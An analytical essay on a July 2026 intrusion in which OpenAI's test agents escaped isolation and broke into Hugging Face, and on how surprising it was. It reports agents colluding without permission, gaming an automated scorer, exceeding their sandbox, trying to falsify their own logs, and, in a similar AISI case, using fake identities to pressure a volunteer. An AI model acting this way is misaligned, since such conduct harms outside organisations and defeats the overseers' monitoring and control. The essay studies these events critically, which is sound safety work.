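An incident needs more than a capable model. Somebody has to run the model where it can reach real systems, the model has to attempt the attack, and outsiders have to find out. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 per cent to the capability existing by July, 30 per cent to a test with a route to the outside, 20 per cent to the model trying it, and 50 per cent to the public hearing of it, each assuming the steps before. The chance of a publicly known incident is then

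0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.024, or 2.4 per cent.

This person would barely be surprised by the capability (0.3 bits) but very surprised by the incident (5.4 bits). The figures are invented, but the gap between them shows why a good forecast of the capability counts for little as a prediction of the incident. Surprise at an incident also doesn't prove that the capability was new. Cotra, who had come third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters, was surprised mainly by the agents' conduct in July.

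A forecast also exists only if someone thought to ask the question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. It had a date, a probability and a fairly clear test. But it was limited to attacks by states on infrastructure, and it had closed by the time a company's own models broke into Hugging Face, so even perfect forecasts on it would not show whether anyone expected that break-in.

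## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, judged step by step

The recorded forecasts help little in judging the Hugging Face intrusion, so the judgement has to be based on what the models did, what earlier tests had measured, and which similar incidents people knew about.

### What happened

OpenAI and outside investigators published separate accounts on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the episode from the first signs in May to the clean-up in late July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7–13 July. Its investigators were Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid, apart from free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their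 conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Around 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack that followed ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

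Some agents found ways to exchange messages, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's network. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used these and further unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network in under 13 hours.

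Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its own agents, and it announced their role on 21 July.

OpenAI said in July that the agents were after the solutions to the test, but METR found that within hours of making contact with one another they had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

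The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were stuck first looked for solutions on other companies' services, and that many then carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. Most of the evidence for motives is the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which can mislead. In July Anthropic accepted Claude's written statements that it thought its surroundings were simulated, but in September it concluded that it should not have relied on them so heavily. Here, at least, the agents' actions match their written reasoning. The investigators told Forlini, for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer.

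OpenAI's choices made an attack on Hugging Face more likely, although nobody told the agents to carry one out. Some agents had reasoning budgets far larger than any customer can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer joined the unapproved communication more often. The choice of tasks also mattered, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700, since (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published its prompt, but METR reports that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the flaw specified in its task.

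### Barry's argument, premise by premise

Barry's argument in his article for Epoch AI can be set out in five steps.

1. Frontier models could already find unknown flaws in real software. GPT-5.6 Sol had found several during Irregular's tests, some of them in widely used programs and mobile devices.
2. They could turn flaws into working exploits. In one case on ExploitBench, Mythos built an exploit that was more reliable than the best earlier human attempt.
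3. They could take over simulated company networks. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so consistently, and the attacks would have taken human experts several working days.
4. The intrusion combined these skills. It used at least three unknown flaws, one after another, to gain more and more access.
5. So people should have expected frontier models, with their safeguards off, to be capable of such an attack.

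The first three premises are well supported, and the fourth fairly describes what a single capable intruder would have had to do. The inference from the fourth to the fifth is doubtful.

A model's scores on individual skills are a poor guide to how well it will combine them. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that in April, Mythos Preview was roughly level with other frontier models on AISI's single tasks, yet it became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack. Barry's third premise partly addresses this objection, because taking over a simulated network requires combining skills. By July, then, models had been tested on combining skills, but it was still uncertain whether success in a simulation would carry over to a real company.

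There were good reasons to doubt it. According to Digital Watch, AISI itself had warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's better-defended network. If Hugging Face's network was more like the better-defended one, Barry's evidence would have predicted failure, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone.

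The live target may have been more like the undefended simulations than one would hope. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July, about two days after the agents first ran commands on its servers. OpenAI concluded that the capabilities measured in simulation "do apply in real-world settings". One success shows that they can, but it doesn't give a success rate, and OpenAI mentions various other failed attempts without saying how many.

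### The model that nobody outside had tested

Barry's evidence is also mostly about the wrong model. He cites scores for Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the research model carried out most of the July intrusion. OpenAI first described that model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and later as comparable in scale, with training aimed at persistence and collaboration. No outside tester had published results for it.

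OpenAI's account of who did what is very weak evidence that the research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more of the agents ran on the research model. Those agents carried out the main chain of the compromise. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the techniques and copied some private data, and when one of them tried to get broader access, the system refused it. Suppose the intrusion had five decisive steps, and every participating agent was equally likely to be the first to manage each one. With 95 per cent of the agents, the research model would have had about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of coming first on all five, even if the two models were equally good.

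A further difficulty is that Barry's tests measured agents working alone or in small approved teams, whereas in July hundreds of agents shared what they found. Sharing can greatly increase the chance of success. For example, an intrusion might need three separate discoveries, with each agent having a 1 per cent chance of making any one of them.

| Arrangement | Chance that the intrusion succeeds |
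|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.01³, or one in a million |
| 700 agents working separately | about 0.07% |
| 700 agents sharing every discovery | (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³, or about 99.7% |

When agents share what they find, the three discoveries can come from different agents, whereas an agent working separately has to make all three itself. The real advantage of sharing must have been smaller than in this example, because copies of the same model tend to fail at the same points, and METR found that the agents got in each other's way. Still, METR's investigators think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They add that this is hard to know without experiments, and that the group never achieved its main aim, a general way to fool the scorer.

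If pooling made the intrusion easier, each agent needed less skill, and it is more plausible that July's frontier models had enough, which favours Barry's position. But the intrusion would then also be weaker evidence of what any one of those agents could do. OpenAI's statement that the agents amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone" supports the same conclusion.

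### Unsurprising in July, surprising in March

Barry also wrote that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol "seem like a break in the trend". This is consistent with his argument, because the break was from the trend that held up to March, and he judged the intrusion against test results published between April and July. Most of the surprise about the capability should therefore have come in the spring.

The break also affects predictions of when anyone will be able to download a model as strong as Mythos. Barry noted that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, had hacking skills between those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out four to seven months earlier. Barry declined to apply the same delay to Mythos, because a lag measured while progress was steady may not hold after a jump.

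### What surprised Cotra

Cotra had read OpenAI's first announcement and knew the benchmark results when she began the investigation, but she still listed five things she had got badly wrong. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. Her surprises fall under capability, propensity or scale, though few fit neatly into one category.

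| What surprised Cotra | Mainly a matter of | What complicates this |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated, and some 700 joined the attack | Scale | OpenAI decided how many agents to run, but not that they should join |
| Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate set up several message boards | Propensity | Setting them up also took skill |
| They attacked in order to deceive the scorer, although they had the answers | Propensity | Only a capable model can pursue such a long plan |
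| They helped one another at the expense of their own tasks | Propensity | They may have treated requests from other agents as instructions |
| They tried to falsify the records of their own actions | Propensity and capability | Nobody knows how well they could have hidden from people |

Cotra counts scale as one of the propensities, which makes sense because the agents were not supposed to be in touch at all.

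But OpenAI decided how many agents ran at once, and a developer can raise that number without changing the model. It helps to separate that decision from the agents' own tendency to join in.

OpenAI had started at least 20,000 agents, if "tens of thousands" is right, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6 per cent of them. Of the 533 agents already active there before the attack, over 90 per cent joined it. But those agents had already broken the rules by communicating, so the second rate doesn't show what an ordinary agent would do if another one asked it to attack a company.

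An experiment OpenAI ran afterwards provides the best evidence that the conduct was mostly a matter of propensity. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. Those instructions don't remove a model's knowledge of hacking. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and a model that behaves well under one set of instructions may not under another.

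The agents' help for one another is harder to classify. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempt at a task but would give the others useful information, and some pressured others to do the same. Cotra called this altruism, but OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool and thinks the habit spread to situations where it had not approved any cooperation. If so, the agents were doing what training had rewarded, though the behaviour is just as dangerous.

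Deception is the most difficult step to judge. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of which were easy to spot and appeared to be tests. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two may be describing different records, but neither explains the discrepancy. Both agree that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and showed little interest in fooling people, so the incident doesn't show how well they would have done against human investigators. METR's count would also exclude any alteration that was good enough to go unnoticed.

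METR's investigators acknowledge another weakness in their evidence. They had six days to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. It made mistakes, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and had itself taken part in the attack. The main counts are probably sound because the investigators could check them against the messages, but the stories about particular agents deserve more caution.

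Cotra compared all this with the cheating that researchers had documented about six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. She wrote that, against that baseline, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody has defined a scale for this, so it is best read as a measure of her alarm. She also predicted that within six months (by about the end of February 2027) frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, but she gave no exact probability.

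### The signals in May and June

OpenAI had more warning than Cotra did. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Others began to find and answer such notes. On 26 May, agents reached the internet when they were not supposed to, and an internal team noticed both this and the messages. The same day, in unrelated work, agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no connection between that activity and the July intrusion.

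The signs grew stronger on 26 June, when agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced it to the evaluation but advised there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI repaired the service, closed the flaw it knew about, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were communicating again.

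Every main element of the intrusion except its size and final target had already appeared inside OpenAI. Agents had communicated without permission, reached the internet, exploited a previously unknown flaw and used strangers' credentials. Incident responders did not know what the messages meant, and OpenAI now says some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner.

These signals also help explain the behaviour. OpenAI's later review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the model sometimes earned rewards for them. The research model was in training while the first message board existed. The model acquired the habit partly through the events that had seemed like mere curiosities in May.

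People outside OpenAI had one good precursor to the July intrusion. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model given a security task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. It set off an alert but did no damage. The case closely resembles the July intrusion, which also involved an impossible task, a persistent model and an attack on the systems around the test. Barry cited this case too, but it supports a different conclusion from his other evidence because it shows what a model was inclined to do.

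AISI also found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. A forecaster could have predicted from this that some model would eventually attack something outside its task, but not that hundreds of agents would do so together.

### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to search their records, and several found that their own models had entered real systems.

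| Tested models | When it happened | How they reached the internet | Cooperation between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude, four incidents | From January 2026 | Left open by mistake | None found |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Left open by mistake | None reported |
| OpenAI's models, Hugging Face | July | Through an unknown flaw | About 1,200 agents |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | 25–28 July | Left open on purpose | Some |
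| A Meta model, one company | Disclosed on 5 August | Left open by mistake | None reported |

Most of these cases needed little skill. Gemini guessed a password in one case and found exposed credentials in the others, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google says the model stopped each time. Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that the other companies' models gained access through configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped on their own.

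The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are also not fully independent. All of them happened in tests built by Irregular, which told The Business Times that they were part of the same issue, so they amount to one mistake that affected several developers. They still show that models from different companies, trained in different ways, will sometimes attack real systems when someone accidentally leaves a route to them open.

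How often they do so is unclear. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, a rate of about 0.004 per cent. Many of the other runs may have had no open connection, so the rate among runs that had one could be much higher. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. That makes its list of cases fairly reliable, but few other developers have described a search on that scale.

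AISI's incident most resembles OpenAI's in how the agents behaved. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The runs were therefore not independent, so the gap between these rates may exaggerate the difference between the two models.

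These cases make "unprecedented" a less accurate description of the Hugging Face attack than it seemed in July. Anthropic's January incident and the RubyGems attack in May both came earlier. Within two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents running on a different developer's model also cooperated, on a small scale, when they were supposed to be separate. By August, OpenAI was claiming only that the Hugging Face attack was the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Even that might be wrong, depending on how closely the agents in the RubyGems attack worked together. No other known case combines a breakout through an unknown flaw, hundreds of cooperating agents, and deep access to another company's systems.

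The record may change again. Google's incidents took place in May but became public only in September, after a newspaper reported them. Google said that it had not needed to announce them because its safety measures had worked. If other companies take the same view, one of them could have an earlier case that it has not disclosed.

### A verdict for each part

The intrusion was new in some respects and expected in others, and a single verdict would hide this.

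| Part of the event | Baseline | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws | Frontier models in early July 2026 | Expected | High |
| The same skills | The trend up to March 2026 | Ahead of trend | Moderate |
| Taking over a live company's systems | Tests on simulated networks by July | Likely for a weakly defended target, uncertain for a strong one | Moderate |
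| Attacking outsiders while under test | Incidents since January, including those disclosed later | Not new | High |
| Hundreds of agents cooperating without permission | Publicly known incidents before July | New | High |
| Long-term plans to deceive the scorer | Cheating documented by early 2026 | Known in kind, much more severe | Moderate |
| The whole combination | The public record up to December 2026 | First known case | Moderate, since disclosures continue |

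Barry is right about the first row, and Cotra is right about the fifth and sixth. Confidence in the second row is only moderate because nobody has tested the models of early 2026 on the same systems. Ptacek's claim that a 2025 model could have done something similar is also untested.

The largest open question is how much the agents' cooperation added. Researchers could test this by building a copy of the two companies' networks and running the research model on it, first with isolated agents and then with agents that can share discoveries, at the same total cost. But METR's investigators could not query that model, and OpenAI has since encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. Researchers could still run the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can already use, and at least learn whether that model becomes much more dangerous when its agents work together.

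## How the verdict is disputed in public

Few people who commented publicly divided the verdict this way. Most gave a single answer, and five answers were common in 2026: the AI had made a real leap, it had taken an expected step, it was doing old things faster, its developer had failed to contain it, or its developer wanted publicity. These answers conflict less than they seem to, and several people gave more than one.

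### The five answers and their best arguments

The case for a real leap rests mainly on exploits. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play", but he agreed that the new models write working exploits without human involvement, combine several flaws into one attack and need less supporting software. Anthropic's Firefox test, in which the previous model almost always failed, supports him. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman went further and wrote that the model, if widely available, would let any criminal hack any major infrastructure, which no published test had shown.

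In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argued that Mythos Preview was an expected step. He pointed out that GPT-4 had succeeded with known flaws in 2024 and that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown ones. He regarded Mythos Preview's 16-point lead on CyberGym as solid incremental progress. His argument is good on finding flaws but weaker on exploiting them, because GPT-4 could have looked up ready-made exploits and CyberGym only requires models to cause a crash.

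The security executive Phil Venables supported Newport's view in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), saying that companies without access to Mythos had run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and "found a ton of vulnerabilities". Their results don't show how many more flaws Mythos would have found.

In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs predicted that hackers would spend the next few months using agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, and would seldom try new methods. He still called this "an impending sea change". If an agent needs one afternoon for an attack that used to take a skilled person ten days, many more organisations become worth attacking, even though a security expert would recognise every step.

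Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told SAN that the real story at Hugging Face was OpenAI's recklessness. The company had reduced its models' guardrails, run them in a badly sealed environment and failed to watch them closely enough to stop them. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared the attack to a chemical spill. He told Combs that if a chemical ate through its container, people would demand accountability instead of marvelling at the engineering.

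OpenAI's own report later supported the complaint about monitoring, since staff had received an alert two weeks before the attack. But finding the unknown flaws that let the agents out was a feat of skill, even if the escape was also a failure of containment. Hutchins's description fits the Google and Meta cases better, because someone there had left the connection open.

Two critics saw OpenAI's announcement as publicity, for different reasons. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She thought it played down the incident by describing a "partnership" with Hugging Face, which drew attention away from OpenAI's conduct and toward its models' abilities. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WTOP, that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the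 public and that investors take stories about dangerous models as evidence that the models are powerful. If Gebru is right, the incident was worse than the announcement suggested, while Thickstun's point is a reason to check whether the announcement overstated the models' abilities.

A person can agree that a capability claim is marketing and still believe the capability is real. In April, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), Schneier said that Mythos might not be a step change. By May, in the interview *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos* (2026), he called it both real and marketing.

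### Two meanings of "not surprising"

Newport and Scott Alexander both denied that anything surprising had happened, but they drew opposite conclusions. Newport wrote of Mythos Preview, "We are not, therefore, talking about a new capability", and wanted readers to stop treating each new model as a catastrophe. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the July attack should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that this was the first security incident he felt "viscerally", and Alexander complained that Altman had read the warnings about AI risk for years and was still caught by surprise.

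They were also making different comparisons, Newport between one model's skills and those of earlier models, and Alexander between an AI system's conduct and what people had predicted. Both could be right about the lack of surprise, but neither man's conclusion follows from that alone. Newport's reassurance is justified only if the existing level of risk was tolerable, yet he writes that language models had already created significant security concerns. Alexander's alarm is justified only if people had not dealt with the danger they foresaw, and the July attack is fairly good evidence that they had not.

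Others used the same idea to assign blame or to oppose restrictions. The Associated Press reported an argument that the outcome "should not have been terribly surprising" because OpenAI had chosen to switch off some safeguards. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier wrote that "lots of models could have done the same thing" and concluded that attempts to control access to such models are futile. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to slow down, called the attack a "warning shot" against making the models smarter, an argument that doesn't depend on whether the capability was new.

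The small amount of damage led to a similar disagreement. Alexander objected to taking comfort from it, since the first symptom of a cancer may be only a mild cough. The comparison shows that a mild first case proves little, but not that later cases will be severe. Doctors have seen how thousands of cancers develop, and nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

### How AISLE's finding changed as it spread

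Much of the argument that Mythos Preview was nothing new relied on AISLE's first experiment, in which Fort showed small models the exact code containing each flaw. Fort himself called the results an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search, and wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree".

But Fort also made bolder statements in the same article. He wrote in his summary that all eight models detected the FreeBSD "exploit", although they had only recognised a flaw and had not built an exploit. Near the end, he concluded that "discovery-grade" capabilities are broadly accessible. A hurried reader could have taken the stronger claim from his article.

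The Decoder announced in the headline of *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* that small open models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs". The article itself was more careful and included several of Fort's caveats. Other writers included fewer of them.

| Fort's caveat | The Decoder | Newport | Schneier, 13 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models saw only the relevant code | Included | Left out | Left out |
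| The prompts contained hints | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Most models also reported a flaw in the repaired code | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Nobody tested whether the models could build a working exploit | Partly included | Left out | Partly included |

Schneier did raise the problem of false alarms four days later, in an essay with David Lie. The Decoder also made a mistake in its opening, where it wrote that two studies showed what "small, openly available models" can do. One of them, by Vidoc Security, used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are neither small nor open.

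Newport's article also made one experiment look like three pieces of evidence. He first reported that the chief executive of Hugging Face said "they" had run Anthropic's examples through small models, as if Hugging Face had done the test. He then listed Fort's experiment at AISLE as a further finding, followed by Schneier's opinion that nobody needed Mythos to find these flaws. But the chief executive was only quoting AISLE, as a reader pointed out in a comment, and Schneier's April post cites AISLE to support the same opinion.

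The claim grew stronger over time. The newsletter Resilient Cyber wrote that AISLE's research "demolishes" the idea that people need to worry only about the few organisations able to train frontier models. In a May post, Schneier (2026) wrote that, with more scaffolding, a smaller, cheaper model was "also just as good" as Mythos at finding flaws. In his later essay on the July attack, he wrote that AISLE had reproduced Mythos's results with a smaller model and a better scaffold. He had more evidence than in April because AISLE had by then built its scanner, but AISLE had reported using it to find only one of the famous flaws Anthropic had publicised.

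Schneier then went much further, using AISLE's experiment on recognising flaws in a few lines of code to support the claim that many models could have broken out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face. Many models may be capable of this, but AISLE had not tested anything like it.

### Who gains from which answer

Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain from one answer or another.

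| Party | What it could gain | Answer that helps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Investment, and a justification for restricting access | The models are a real leap |
| AISLE and other makers of scanners | Customers | A good scaffold matters more than the best model |
| Hugging Face | Wider use of open models | Open models are strong and useful for defence |
| Safety campaigners | Support for regulation or a slowdown | The danger is real and growing |

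AISLE uses Fort's result to promote the system it sells. Its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites his work while recommending specialist systems, and one of the company's executives gave talks called "The Myth of Mythos". AISLE's investors include Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face (AISLE, 2025). Wolf was already an investor when Hugging Face's chief executive, his co-founder, repeated AISLE's finding.

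Schneier also has a connection to AISLE. AISLE's *Events* describes him as an "AISLE Advisor" in its entry for a meeting in Prague on 29 June 2026. It gives no starting date, so it is unclear whether he had the role when he cited the company in April. The essay on the July attack, which he posted on his website on 3 August, cites AISLE again without mentioning the role. AISLE has quoted his praise in its publicity. He gave that praise in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was not a reaction to that announcement.

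Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, but it also promoted its own version of events. It had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the attack after American models refused to help. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts that praised the model's "heroic stand". Alexander replied that the model had only examined records of the attack afterwards. His own version, in which the agents got everything they were looking for and left, also conflicts with later reports that Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access. Within days, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations formed an alliance to promote open security tools. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses in his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic, saw it mostly as a lobbying effort.

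An interest is a reason to ask for evidence. It doesn't refute what the person says. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is a real leap. Its developer would announce a leap 90 per cent of the time if there was one, and 60 per cent of the time if there wasn't. After the announcement, the chance is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

The announcement is weak evidence, so it only slightly raises the chance that the leap is real. Suppose instead that a well-known sceptic concedes that the leap is real, and would do so 40 per cent of the time if it was but only 5 per cent of the time if it wasn't. The chance then rises from 50 per cent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent.

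Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, made a concession of this kind in July, having collected sceptical responses to Mythos Preview in April. He wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had "stacked the deck" by removing safeguards, and he agreed with an engineer who thought OpenAI's report read like marketing. He nevertheless concluded that Mythos "is no fluke". His conclusion deserves more weight than praise from Anthropic would, though he relied on OpenAI's account and had no separate test.

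Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also spoke against his own side's interest. Many people worried about AI safety said the July attack proved that current methods of training models to behave well don't work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not applied those methods to some of the models, though Alexander noted that this was only a guess. Shlegeris warned that people who overclaimed could "look foolish when more evidence comes out".

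A conflict of interest should not end the discussion, as the AISLE example shows. Fort had a commercial reason to make small models look good, but he published the full transcripts and later added results on repaired code that weakened his case. Anyone can check that work without trusting AISLE.

### How well the publicity explanation holds up

In his July column on what he calls "AI denialism", Newton said it was ridiculous to call the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt, as some people had told him it was, because OpenAI's models had hacked one of its partners, the company hadn't noticed for several days, and law enforcement had become involved. Others had told him that agents have no real intentions, or that they only imitate hacker stories from their training data. Newton replied that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care which of these is true.

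The facts he cites show that the attack was real. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before anyone there knew that OpenAI was responsible, and outside investigators later read the agents' transcripts. But Hutchins accepted that the attack was real. He accused OpenAI of publishing "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Newton briefly considers a version of this accusation and doubts that any benefit to OpenAI would outweigh the harm. A guest on a Tech Policy Press podcast similarly said that no lab would want such an incident. Both are probably right, but a company can regret an accident and still describe it in the most flattering way.

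Altman's statement that OpenAI paused training after the attack has the same limitation. Alexander argued that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to stop training, because a pause delays products and costs money. He admitted that the argument is weaker because Altman didn't say whether the pause covered one model or all of them, or how important the affected model was. He also wrote that he would "eat crow" if OpenAI had needed to reorganise its computers anyway. The pause is modest evidence that OpenAI took the attack seriously, but almost no evidence about how capable its models are.

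Comparing the July announcement with the August reports is a better test of exaggeration. The announcement did not say how many agents took part, and the number surprised even Cotra. A company trying to make its models sound frightening would have had good reason to include that number, although OpenAI may not have known it yet. The comparison gives more support to Gebru's version of the charge, that the announcement underplayed the incident, than to the suspicion that OpenAI exaggerated it.

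The publicity explanation for Mythos Preview is harder to test. The Decoder reports that the Financial Times cited several unnamed people who said Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, the restricted release is poor evidence that the model was dangerous, though the shortage isn't good evidence that it was harmless either, since Anthropic could have had both reasons.

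### What outsiders can't check

In April, outsiders could not run the Anthropic model whose capabilities were in dispute, but they could run the models it was being compared with. The sceptics' evidence was therefore easier to check than Anthropic's, but it covered only those other models. Schneier and Lie, in an essay on Schneier on Security, compared Anthropic's examples to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed with 89 per cent of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198. That figure is useful, but it does not cover anything the reviewers did not see. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for academic researchers.

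What the public knew about the July attack depended on what the companies were willing to disclose. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that no policy on the risks of frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government body. Commentators guessed at the missing details. Schneier wrote that the unreleased model was "almost certainly GPT-6", and Alexander had made the same guess, but OpenAI's next statement contradicted them both.

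The rules for reporting security flaws add another delay. In April they kept most of Mythos Preview's findings secret, so critics could reasonably call Anthropic's claims unsupported, and Anthropic could reasonably reply that publishing the proof would help attackers.

The same delay hides what earlier systems could do. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's account of twelve flaws its system found in the widely used encryption library. AISLE reported them privately in the autumn and winter of 2025, but the public did not learn of them until 27 January 2026. Someone who listed AI's known capabilities in December would have missed all twelve, set the baseline too low, and then found Mythos Preview more surprising than they should have.

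### Questions to ask about an expert's quotation

Most readers encounter these arguments as one sentence from an expert in a news story. Four questions can help them judge how much to conclude from it.

1. Which sense of "new" does the speaker mean: a first known occurrence, something beyond earlier models, a result ahead of trend, or something nobody forecast?
2. What is the speaker comparing it with, and from what date?
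3. What access did the speaker have to the model, the records or the code?
4. What did somebody actually test, and was it the same task?

Schneier said that lots of other models could have carried out the same attack. He was referring to open models of July 2026, such as Kimi K3, in better scaffolds. He doesn't claim to have had access to OpenAI's research model or its records, and the test he cites was about finding flaws in code. His remark is therefore a prediction, because nobody has tested whether those models could carry out the attack.

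Alexander's "bog-standard" remark claims that people had foreseen this kind of event. He was comparing the event with years of public writing about AI risk, so he didn't need special access or a test of the model. The remark is easier to support than Schneier's because it claims less. Someone who quotes it to show that the models' hacking skill was ordinary is misapplying it, because Alexander wasn't discussing their skill.

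## What the verdict changes for release decisions and regulation

Whether a "nothing new" verdict supports a conclusion like Schneier's, that controlling access to capable models is futile, depends on the decision at stake.

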